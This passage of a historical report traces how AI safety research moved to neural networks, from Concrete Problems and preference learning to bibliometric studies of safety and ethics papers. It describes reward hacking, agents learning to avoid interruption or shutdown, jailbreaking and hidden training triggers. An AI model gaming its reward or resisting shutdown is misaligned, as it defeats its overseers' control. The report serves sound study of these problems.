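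In March and April 2015 Karnofsky talked to Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah about the state of machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) describes their jobs. Amodei, a biophysicist by training, worked on speech recognition at Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, in a field that had recently switched to deep networks. Olah was at Google, where he visualised neural networks to find out what they do internally. Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, worked on statistical reasoning for problems too large to compute exactly. Neural networks were not central to his research.

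The sixteen pages of notes mention the risks of AI in only one line, in a list of goals that industry might neglect, next to technology for developing countries and the automation of elite jobs. But Karnofsky had asked about the whole field, so the short mention is weak evidence of how worried the three men were.

Steinhardt complained that the two main conferences sent each paper for review to people who had written similar ones, which rewarded small advances. Researchers also expected every paper to include an experiment in which a new algorithm beat an old one. Olah pointed out that Google had software for large experiments that many researchers elsewhere lacked. A job in machine learning could therefore give people the means to experiment on neural networks but discourage them from asking unusual questions.

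In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt (2015) tried to interest other researchers in such questions. He argued that AI deserves at least as much engineering care as a bridge, and in the long run probably extra precautions. The first claim relied only on problems that existing systems already had. A model with hundreds of thousands of weights is hard to interpret, and it may fail on data only slightly different from its training data. One program for recognising names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked similar.

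His second claim rested partly on a difference between knowledge and values. An AI system with a false belief will make bad predictions and can use them to correct the belief, but a system that has learned the wrong goal gets no comparable signal. Programmers still wrote almost all goals by hand, so Steinhardt proposed research on systems that learn goals from people. He warned that simply copying behaviour would not work, because people often act against their own values.

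This was MIRI's problem of goal specification, but with a remedy proposed by a machine-learning researcher. Steinhardt called MIRI's 2014 agenda a big step in the right direction, though he did not necessarily endorse it.

### Concrete problems

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) turned these concerns into a list of suggested experiments. By then Amodei had moved to Google Brain, where Olah and Dan Mané also worked. Of the other coauthors, Steinhardt was still at Stanford, Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman was at OpenAI, a laboratory founded six months earlier.

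Their subject was accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system does something harmful instead. They traced accidents to three sources. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The right objective may be too expensive to check often, which creates the problem of oversight. Or the objective may be fine and the learning may go wrong, during exploration or when conditions change. An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates each problem:

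| Problem | What the robot might do | Suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster | Have an agent move a block past vases that it was never told to avoid |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Put agents in simulated worlds where they can distort their own perception |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every decision | Show an agent its reward in only 10% of episodes |
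| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build toy worlds whose disasters a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Train a speech recogniser that knows when it is unsure of noisy or accented speech |

Most of these worries were not new. The second experiment adapts a "delusion box" from earlier theoretical work on agents that fool themselves into seeing a high reward. Amodei and colleagues also used Soares's example of the evolved circuit that turned into a radio. Soares had asked for better theory, but they wanted to provoke similar failures on purpose and test remedies, since most work on reward hacking until then had been theoretical.

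Their discussion of side effects shows how hard even a modest remedy is to specify. One could subtract a penalty for changing the world:

reward = reward for the task − c × d(current state, starting state)

Here d measures how different the two states are, and c sets the size of the penalty. An agent with this reward would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A better version compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always harmless, for example when the agent is carrying a heavy box. The choice of d is also a problem, because it may determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant change or no change.

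Other parts of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draw on its authors' work with neural networks. Some of them had seen speech systems produce confident but wrong transcripts of noisy recordings, and Amodei's job at Baidu had been to reduce such errors. The paper warns that if a neural network computes the reward, adversarial examples could make it output falsely high values. An agent searching for reward would then have the same reason as an attacker to find those examples. The paper suggests adversarial training as one defence, a technique from the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method.

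*Concrete Problems* was a research agenda that surveyed about 170 papers and proposed experiments but reported no new ones. It was not restricted to deep learning, although it often pointed to methods that nobody had yet tried on deep networks.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* barely mentions superintelligence and says that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described most earlier discussion as hypothetical and speculative. The paper's approach probably also reflected its intended audience. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei for the Future of Life Institute, recalled researchers at White House events that summer who insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Still, the paper's motive makes it AI safety research. Karnofsky (2016), in a piece also titled *Concrete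 Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it to readers who wanted to know whether research could reduce the risks of advanced AI.

Grounding the subject in machine learning had a drawback. Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of their problems with real cases and looked for aspects that such frameworks do not adequately address.

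### Learning a goal from comparisons

The first well-known experiment came from OpenAI in December 2016. Jack Clark and Amodei, who had moved there that summer, described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored about 20% more than human players. This was reward hacking by a real learning system, and the game's designers had not noticed the flaw in the objective they wrote.

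Six months later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested a way to avoid writing the objective at all. Most of its six authors worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. They gave misalignment between human values and AI objectives as a reason for the work, citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*.

Their method trains two deep networks, one that chooses the agent's actions and one that predicts how much people will like them. Three processes run at the same time:

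1. The agent acts in a game or simulation, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its network to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell.
3. Training adjusts the reward network so that its predictions fit all the comparisons collected so far.

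The reward network gives each moment of a clip a number. Let R_A and R_B be the totals for clips A and B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

If the totals are 3 and 2, this is e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

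Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. In the example, this loss is about 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a less probable answer changes the network more. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps any predicted probability from reaching 100%.

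To save human effort, they trained three reward networks and mostly asked people about pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed. This was a crude way to find informative questions, and in some tasks randomly chosen pairs worked better.

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds for each pair. In eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to ordinary training on the true score. In one task, human judgments worked much better than artificial ones computed from the score, because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

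The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human judgments did better than agents trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers ran the human version of each experiment only once, so small differences mean little.

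The researchers then used comparisons they made themselves to teach behaviours for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in less than an hour from 900 comparisons. With 800 comparisons, another robot learned to move forward on one leg. An agent playing Enduro learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background confused it.

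The experiments also produced a failure of the kind AI safety researchers worried about. In one test, the researchers computed comparisons from the score and gathered them all at the start of training. The reward network captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. Gathering new comparisons during training prevented this because they also covered the agent's new behaviour. When people make the comparisons, this remedy depends on their ability to recognise bad behaviour when they watch it.

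Riad Akrour and colleagues, among others, had already used learning from comparisons for simpler tasks, with features designed by hand. Christiano and colleagues made it cheap enough for deep networks. According to the version of their paper presented at NIPS, people judged only about 0.1% of the agent's experience. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated costs of $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

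The method also weakens an old objection to neural networks, that no line of their code specifies the utility function. Here a separate network serves as the utility function. People can check its predictions against their own judgment and correct them, although its weights are no easier to read than any other network's. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that they first trained the agent on these demonstrations, then assumed that people would always prefer a demonstration to the agent's own attempts.

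### Utility theory at Berkeley

A different group approached the same problem without deep learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) described a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has to work that out from what the person does. Stuart Russell had helped to introduce inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour, in 2000. In the 2016 version, the person may also behave differently to teach the robot.

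In one of the paper's examples, the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking that θ could be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52:

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
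|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

A person working alone would make two paperclips. The robot would then infer that paperclips are clearly more valuable and make too many of them. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less to the person but signals that the two are worth about the same, if the robot understands the signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the behaviour that is best for a person acting alone can be worse for the person and robot together, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises. They also showed how to turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information, and gave an approximate algorithm.

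This work used no deep networks. In the main experiment, a robot moved around a small grid, and its reward was a weighted sum of a few hand-designed features. Yet the Berkeley researchers were well established in machine learning. They presented the paper at NIPS, and one of them, Pieter Abbeel, was a leading researcher in deep reinforcement learning. In the same year, Abbeel, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine published a method that used a neural network to infer goals from demonstrations, so the Berkeley group had both the skills to use deep networks and a relevant example to follow.

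Two years later, some of the same researchers were still improving the exact theory. The planning problem grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. In their solutions to larger problems, people taught and robots learned from the teaching, as the theory predicted.

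The location explanation does not fit this case well, since these researchers feared dangerous AI and worked among experts on deep networks but did not use deep networks themselves. The outlook explanation may not fit any better. Russell and his colleagues thought in terms of utility functions, but so did Christiano and colleagues, who described their own method as a special case of the Berkeley game in which the person can only state preferences. A more modest explanation is that the Berkeley group wanted to know what an ideal robot should infer from an ideal teacher, and a small problem with an exact solution answers that better than a large one with an approximate solution.

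### An off switch for learning agents

Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had also asked how to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. Burden and colleagues summarise an argument by Soares and others that no fixed utility for being switched off works well. The system resists shutdown if that utility is too low, and tries to make people press the shutdown button if it is too high. A system that is exactly indifferent has an incentive to take risks, because it can force a shutdown whenever one goes badly.

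Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford turned the problem of interrupting an agent into a question about learning in "Safely Interruptible Agents", presented at the 2016 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. An agent that loses reward whenever somebody interrupts it may learn to avoid interruptions, for instance by disabling the stop button. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, already avoids this problem and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change.

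Both algorithms estimate the value of each action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action.
- Sarsa uses the value of the next action that the agent actually takes.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 7 for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from outside. On half of its trips outside, somebody orders it back in because of rain, and it gets only 2. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and values a trip at 6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best available action, which is to keep working, even when the robot was not allowed to take it. It therefore still values a trip at 10, and the interruptions do not change the robot's preference for going outside.

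Orseau and Armstrong did not use deep networks either. Their proofs concern agents that can learn an exact value for every situation, and idealised agents that no computer could run. The first kind includes Q-learning, which DeepMind had famously combined with a deep network to play Atari games. But a deep network only estimates values, so the proofs do not automatically apply to it. Orseau had been writing about idealised agents since at least his 2011 work with Mark Ring, and he was still using the same methods in 2016, after joining a deep-learning laboratory.

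### Three researchers who changed methods

Jan Leike, by contrast, took up deep learning after changing jobs. He wrote a doctoral thesis on idealised agents under Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, and in 2016 he published the theoretical paper with Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI. He joined DeepMind that year, and by June 2017 he had co-authored the experiments on human preferences, which used deep networks throughout.

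In 2015, before he joined OpenAI, Christiano was a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley, writing essays on how to control AI systems built by machine learning. Taylor and colleagues cite his argument that alignment techniques must keep working as systems become more capable, or developers will have to choose between safety and efficiency. The section on oversight in *Concrete Problems* draws heavily on another of the essays, about agents that see their reward only occasionally. Christiano did part of his work on that paper as a contractor at OpenAI, and he published experiments on deep networks after joining the company.

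Amodei took a third route. He met MIRI's staff in 2013, then joined Baidu in 2014 and trained speech networks there. He published on the safety of such systems only later. By then he already knew the methods, and each move took him to another laboratory that used deep learning. His moves therefore cannot explain why he began using neural networks for safety research when he did, but they meant he needed no new training for it.

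The examples of Leike and Christiano support a limited version of the location explanation, in which working in a laboratory helped people run experiments but did not necessarily give them their research question. Even this is uncertain, because people choose their employers. A theorist who has already decided to train neural networks has a good reason to join OpenAI or DeepMind, so that earlier decision may explain the experiments better than the laboratory does.

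### Dating the uptake

*Concrete Problems* is the best candidate for the first research agenda inside machine learning. It appeared nearly 45 months after the ImageNet contest. Steinhardt's 2015 list is an earlier candidate, but it dealt with AI in general and included economic and strategic questions. MIRI released a machine-learning agenda about a month after *Concrete Problems*, so working inside the field made almost no difference to when an agenda appeared. The difference was in the research that followed, since OpenAI had an experiment by December and MIRI's agenda produced none.

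The first experiment, CoastRunners, came nearly 51 months after ImageNet, though someone may have run a less well-known one earlier. If the experiment must include an attempted solution as well as a failure, the date is June 2017, a little over 56 months after ImageNet. Burden and colleagues place the turn from theory towards empirical work shortly after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, but the first experiments came about two years after that.

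In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, had a person block an agent's disastrous moves in Atari games until a trained network could take over the blocking. Their work shows that people could run such experiments without working at a large AI company. The same year, DeepMind researchers tested two standard deep-learning agents in small simulated worlds designed around safety problems, and neither agent handled the problems satisfactorily.

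Most of the new safety experiments used neural networks, apart from some at Berkeley, but there were very few experiments. Whether using neural networks was common practice therefore depends on what one counts. In June 2018, jbkjr wrote in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* that the first work of this kind had begun only in the last couple of years, and listed five examples. Three were papers on technical methods, and the other two were *Concrete Problems* and a report on malicious uses of AI.

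## 2018 to 2026: three communities studying the same models

In June 2018, the month of jbkjr's short list, OpenAI introduced GPT, a language model. A language model is a deep network that learns to predict the next word of a text. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word. A network trained to lower this loss over enormous amounts of text can also answer questions, translate and write programs, without separate training for each task.

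Before language models, the three communities had mostly studied different models. Fairness researchers worked with loan records, robustness researchers with photographs and safety researchers with video games. A single language model can sort job applications, obey or refuse a dangerous request and act as an agent, so all three communities had a reason to study it. They also had a training method in common. In earlier safety experiments, people had chosen between two video clips to train a model. OpenAI and other companies used the same method to turn language models into chatbots, but had people choose between two written answers.

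Universities soon could not afford to build the leading models. Transformer reports that less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in deep learning. A leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. Academics could still study the models that companies released.

### One agenda for robustness and alignment

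Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, put robustness and alignment into a single research agenda. The four authors came from both sides. Nicholas Carlini had broken many defences against adversarial examples, while John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had helped to write *Concrete Problems*. They described their subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. They divided it into four problems:

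- **Robustness** means keeping a model working under attack and in unusual situations, such as when a traffic officer holds a stop sign upside down.
- **Monitoring** means noticing that something is wrong, for example that somebody has planted a hidden trigger in the training data, or that a larger model has gained an ability nobody tested for.
- **Alignment** means giving a system goals that match human values and getting it to pursue them.
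- **External safety** means reducing dangers around the system, such as cyberattacks on the computers that run it.

Their main link between robustness and alignment concerns learned rewards. Suppose a network scores 1,000 plans by how good people would find them. Of these, 999 are worth between 0 and 5, and the network misjudges each by at most 1. The last plan is worth −10, but the network overrates it by 20, so it scores 10. Anyone who tests the network on a few random plans will probably find it accurate. But an agent that searches for the highest score will choose the worst plan every time, because no other plan can score more than 6.

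The agent has found an adversarial example without an attacker. *Concrete Problems* had already warned of this in its discussion of reward hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions must be adversarially robust, so alignment research depends on the success of robustness research. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they also wanted robustness researchers to spend less time on tiny alterations to images. They mention fairness when discussing alignment, as one of the values a system might learn.

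The two literatures were still largely separate when the agenda appeared. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used a map of science that groups papers by their citations. The largest robustness cluster held 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial examples. *Concrete Problems* was written to interest machine-learning researchers, but it was in a different cluster of 1,268 papers, where the other most-cited works were Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and futurist books by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. The map dates from before August 2021, so the new agenda could not have affected it.

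### Attacks and bias in language models

Language models changed what robustness researchers meant by an attack. A chatbot's reply, unlike an image, usually has no correct label. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and attackers try to get the forbidden answers anyway, which researchers call jailbreaking. Because an attacker can write anything, a limit on the size of the change matters much less than it did for images. The defender must also avoid refusing harmless requests, just as a spam filter must not block ordinary mail. In these respects, jailbreaking is more like the spam contest of 2004 than the invisible image alterations of 2013.

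Silva and Oduro (2026) provide the best evidence on how much of this work reached conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, they used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on titles and abstracts. Among 2,182 papers on AI safety, they counted 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), 398 on alignment training, 127 on adversarial robustness and 124 on safeguards. Papers on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Silva and Oduro put robustness work on image models in a different class, so these figures show how quickly work on language models grew, but not how many robustness researchers stopped working on images.

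Theory in the style of MIRI fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because researchers published far more safety papers of other kinds. The number of theory papers stayed about the same, at six of 34 in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 in 2025.

Fairness researchers now had to assess open-ended text as well as decisions. Equalised odds still works if a language model accepts or rejects job applicants, because an auditor can count the mistakes in each group. It doesn't apply directly to a story or a conversation, where the concern may be that the model repeats a stereotype or understands some dialects poorly. Silva and Oduro counted 690 papers on stereotypes and similar harms, and 205 on systems that work worse for some groups. The largest fairness topic, with 883 papers, was still who gets loans, jobs and other goods.

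They also give a rough count of papers on race by type of model. In 2020, one of about 17 such papers studied language models or other generative models, which produce text or images. In 2025, 37 of about 69 did. By the earlier test of common practice, this part of fairness research had taken up generative models by 2025. The count relies on keywords and covers only a small part of the field, but it suggests a much larger change than the fairness papers on tabular data did.

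Some of this work examines methods that safety researchers develop. Developers filter training data to remove offensive text, or train models not to produce it. Several papers from 2020 to 2025 found that these measures harm some users, especially speakers of African American English, for instance when a filter flags ordinary dialect as abuse. One, presented in 2025, concerned alignment training. According to Silva and Oduro, these papers presented the harm as an ethical problem rather than a safety failure.

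The two groups also looked for different kinds of evidence. The table shows the share of papers that used each kind, and a paper could use several:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies with people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Harm to people or social groups appeared in 11.3% of safety abstracts and 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Part of this gap comes from the sorting rules, which put most work on social bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro, who argue that AI safety neglects racism, therefore also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

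The subjects of safety and ethics papers have nevertheless become more alike. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. They turned each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers, and measured how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity rose over the years, mostly because safety papers came to resemble the typical ethics paper. Ethics researchers had also begun to write about jailbreaking, and both groups criticised the benchmarks for comparing models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent increase, since they make everyone's prose more alike.

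### Who writes papers with whom

Similar papers do not imply that their authors know each other. Roytburg and Miller looked for collaboration directly, by mapping who had written papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them in four steps:

1. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms.
2. A language model discarded those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.
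3. They gave each paper a score, the number of safety terms divided by the number of safety and ethics terms together. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed.
4. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers.

The researchers found that 83.1% of co-authorship links among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers joined people in the same community. The result was statistically significant, and they concluded that the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual.

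The figure is less straightforward than it looks, because 51% of those authors counted as mixed. The percentages in the study make it possible to work out roughly what happened to them. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% lead to another safety researcher, so there are 2.77 internal links for each one that crosses to the other side (0.735 / 0.265). For ethics researchers the figure is 68.2%, or 2.14 internal links for each crossing. Together that makes 4.91 internal links for each crossing, and

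4.91 / (4.91 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published total exactly, and the same calculation reproduces Roytburg and Miller's figure for links between papers. The calculation works only if there are exactly two groups, so they seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Leaving them out would have removed the people most likely to connect the two communities.

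The labelling method also produces part of the result. Each author's label depends on the words in their papers, so co-authors, who share papers, tend to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this similarity between co-authors, so the test does not correct for it. Some of the separation is probably still real. With two sides of similar size, about half of the links would stay within one side if people ignored the division, but 83.1% did.

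The study's most quoted finding, that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, is weaker evidence of a divide. To measure these connections, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and counted how many included the best-connected people. The top 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains. With the safety and ethics labels assigned at random, the figure was 86.4%. A few prolific people would therefore connect most of this network even if nobody distinguished safety from ethics.

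The two communities also appear less separate when longer chains are counted along with direct links. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers were connected, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher.

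The study has a more basic limitation for robustness, because its safety terms include robustness, distributional shift and explainability. A computer-vision group that has never thought about dangerous AI can therefore count as a safety group. Since the study classes both robustness and alignment researchers as safety researchers by definition, it cannot show whether the two groups work together, which was the hope expressed in the 2021 agenda.

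### Two definitions of safety

Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition, taken from the policies in which leading AI companies set out the dangers that would make them act. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. This table compares it with Roytburg and Miller's broader one:

| | Broader definition | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by | Keywords, after a language model removed irrelevant papers | A language model's judgment of the main focus |
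| Attacks on image classifiers | Safety | Reliability, a separate class |
| Attacks on language models | Safety | Safety |
| Explanations for people affected by a decision | Safety, if the paper uses terms such as "explainability" | Ethics |
| Social bias in language models | Ethics | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem |
| Safety papers found | 2,874, plus some of the 609 mixed ones | 2,182 |

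Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of the earlier study for the 4,317 papers that both had classified. They agreed with 81.1% of the earlier ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. They put another 31.0% of the earlier safety papers under reliability and 32.1% under general machine learning, where authors often use words such as "safe" in another sense. Researchers evidently agree much more on what counts as AI ethics than on what counts as AI safety, so claims about how much safety research exists are hard to interpret without a definition.

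By the narrower definition, the number of safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The sharpest rise, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025.

Some of this growth comes from how safety is defined. A researcher who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and attacks on language models in 2025 would be counted as moving from reliability to safety, even with the same colleagues and motives. The definition cannot explain all of the growth, though. The number of safety papers on interpretability, which aims to work out what happens inside a model, rose from 19 in 2020 to more than 400 in 2025, even though their share of all safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5%.

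This report separates AI safety from its neighbours by why people did the research, which neither definition considers. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on the four topics closest to the fear of dangerous AI: controlling systems that may work against their operators, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. But a person who worries about scheming may well publish on interpretability or training instead. The number of safety papers motivated by that fear therefore lies between 28 and 2,182, a range too wide to be useful.

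Silva and Oduro also report that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences, which published 97.5% of all the papers in the data. The three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers, but these were 3.7% of all papers there, a slightly higher share than safety had overall. Safety researchers who published at these ten conferences were therefore spread across them much as other researchers were. Ethics researchers were unusual, since about a third of their papers went to the three small conferences devoted to the subject.

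Both datasets begin in 2020, so they don't cover 2012 to 2017, the years that matter most for determining who took up neural networks first. They also leave out journals, preprints that no conference accepted, company reports and forum posts. The 97.1% figure describes only where published conference papers appeared, so it excludes people who publish only on forums.

### Research outside the conferences

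Much AI safety research never reaches a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could collect ethics papers from the complete proceedings of two conferences, but AI safety still had no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Instead, they took 383 safety papers from an earlier collection and gathered the other 1,397 from the work of individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and MIRI. They left out blog posts because these usually lack the necessary author and date data.

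People who work at companies may not be free to publish what they want. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about what their staff could publish from around 2022, as the companies began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review.

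Researchers at non-profits more often complain about how long publication takes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Many of these organisations depend on a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given over $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Young researchers can find training, a salary and readers in this network without a university or a conference.

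*Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) gives the fullest account of why such people stay away. Krueger distinguished three AI safety communities: people in universities, people at companies that build large models, and everyone else, who mostly meet on web forums and through effective altruism. When he urged members of the last group to publish at machine-learning conferences, they gave the reasons mentioned earlier, such as already having all the collaborators they wanted. He replied that they were overlooking people they had never met who might have useful expertise, at a time when machine-learning researchers were becoming interested in AI safety. He concluded that if members of the group had no incentive to write for those people, funders should require it.

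Krueger also offered a less flattering explanation, that not publishing protects researchers from competition. Anyone who wants to work on the same problem must come and talk to them, and a more experienced competitor is less likely to show that their work is wrong. He said he was not accusing anybody of planning this. Several readers objected that posts on a public forum are free and often easier to read than papers. One thought it much more likely that people either judged the burden of publishing correctly or exaggerated it because academic writing is tedious.

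The most substantial objection was about time. An alignment researcher who works on ideas from neuroscience wrote that for some projects, preparing conference papers would cut the time left for research and for discussion with close colleagues by half or more. The researcher argued that academics who worried about AI risk were already explaining the ideas to outsiders, so others could concentrate on developing them. Another researcher answered that publication is a public good. The author does all the work and others get most of the benefit, so everyone publishes too little. The second researcher also thought that reviewers would quickly reject much forum research because it unknowingly repeats earlier work. Language researchers have made the same complaint about newcomers to interpretability, according to Transformer.

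Krueger relied on a few conversations, which he admitted to stylising, and as a professor he naturally valued academic papers. But his critics mostly disputed whether staying away from academic publishing was a mistake, and hardly any denied that people did stay away, so that part of his account is fairly credible. It may be getting out of date, since a later comment on his post noted significant movement towards academic publishing over the previous two years, which fits the jump in conference papers in 2024.

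### Same models, different colleagues

A person's employer and community can differ. Someone may come across AI risk in a student reading group, take a job building language models at a large company, and still get most of their ideas about safety from a forum outside work. That person works in machine learning by any ordinary standard, but most of the people whose opinions they care about may not.

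By 2025 the AI safety community as a whole worked almost entirely on neural networks without having merged with its neighbours. Hardly any of the 2,182 safety papers belong to the old theoretical tradition. Safety researchers do not always publish at conferences, but when they do, they use the same ones as the rest of machine learning. They seem to write mostly with other safety researchers rather than with ethics researchers, and many have separate employers and funders. Neither bibliometric study recorded what the researchers had studied or with whom.

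Colleagues may still have mattered in earlier years. In 2013, experimenting on a deep network usually meant training one, which took skills, software and hardware that few people outside machine learning had. By 2025, people could download a trained model or send questions to one over the internet, so they had less need of co-authors from machine learning for a first experiment. Access to the largest models, however, had come to depend more on the employer. Because the effect of "location" is not fixed, recent data cannot establish what it was in 2013. Employer, training, collaborators and place of publication each need separate evidence from the years in which the communities made their choices.

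## Does location or outlook explain the order?

The only way to tell which explanation is better is to compare when the communities first turned to neural networks. The table puts these dates on one scale by counting months from October 2012, the month after the ImageNet contest, with October as month 0. Some figures are therefore one lower than the elapsed times in earlier sections.

| Marker | Adversarial examples | Fairness | AI safety |
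|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment on any neural network | September 2013 (11) | November 2015 (37), or June 2013 (8) on a generous reading | December 2016 (50) |
| First experiment on a deep network | December 2013 (14) | November 2015 (37) | December 2016 (50) |
| First attempted remedy | December 2013 (14) | November 2015 (37) | June 2017 (56) |
| First agenda about such models | None clear | None before 2018 | June 2016 (44) |
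| Common practice | 2016 or 2017 (39 to 62) | After 2018 (later than 74), for tabular data | About 2017 (51 to 62), counting only experiments |

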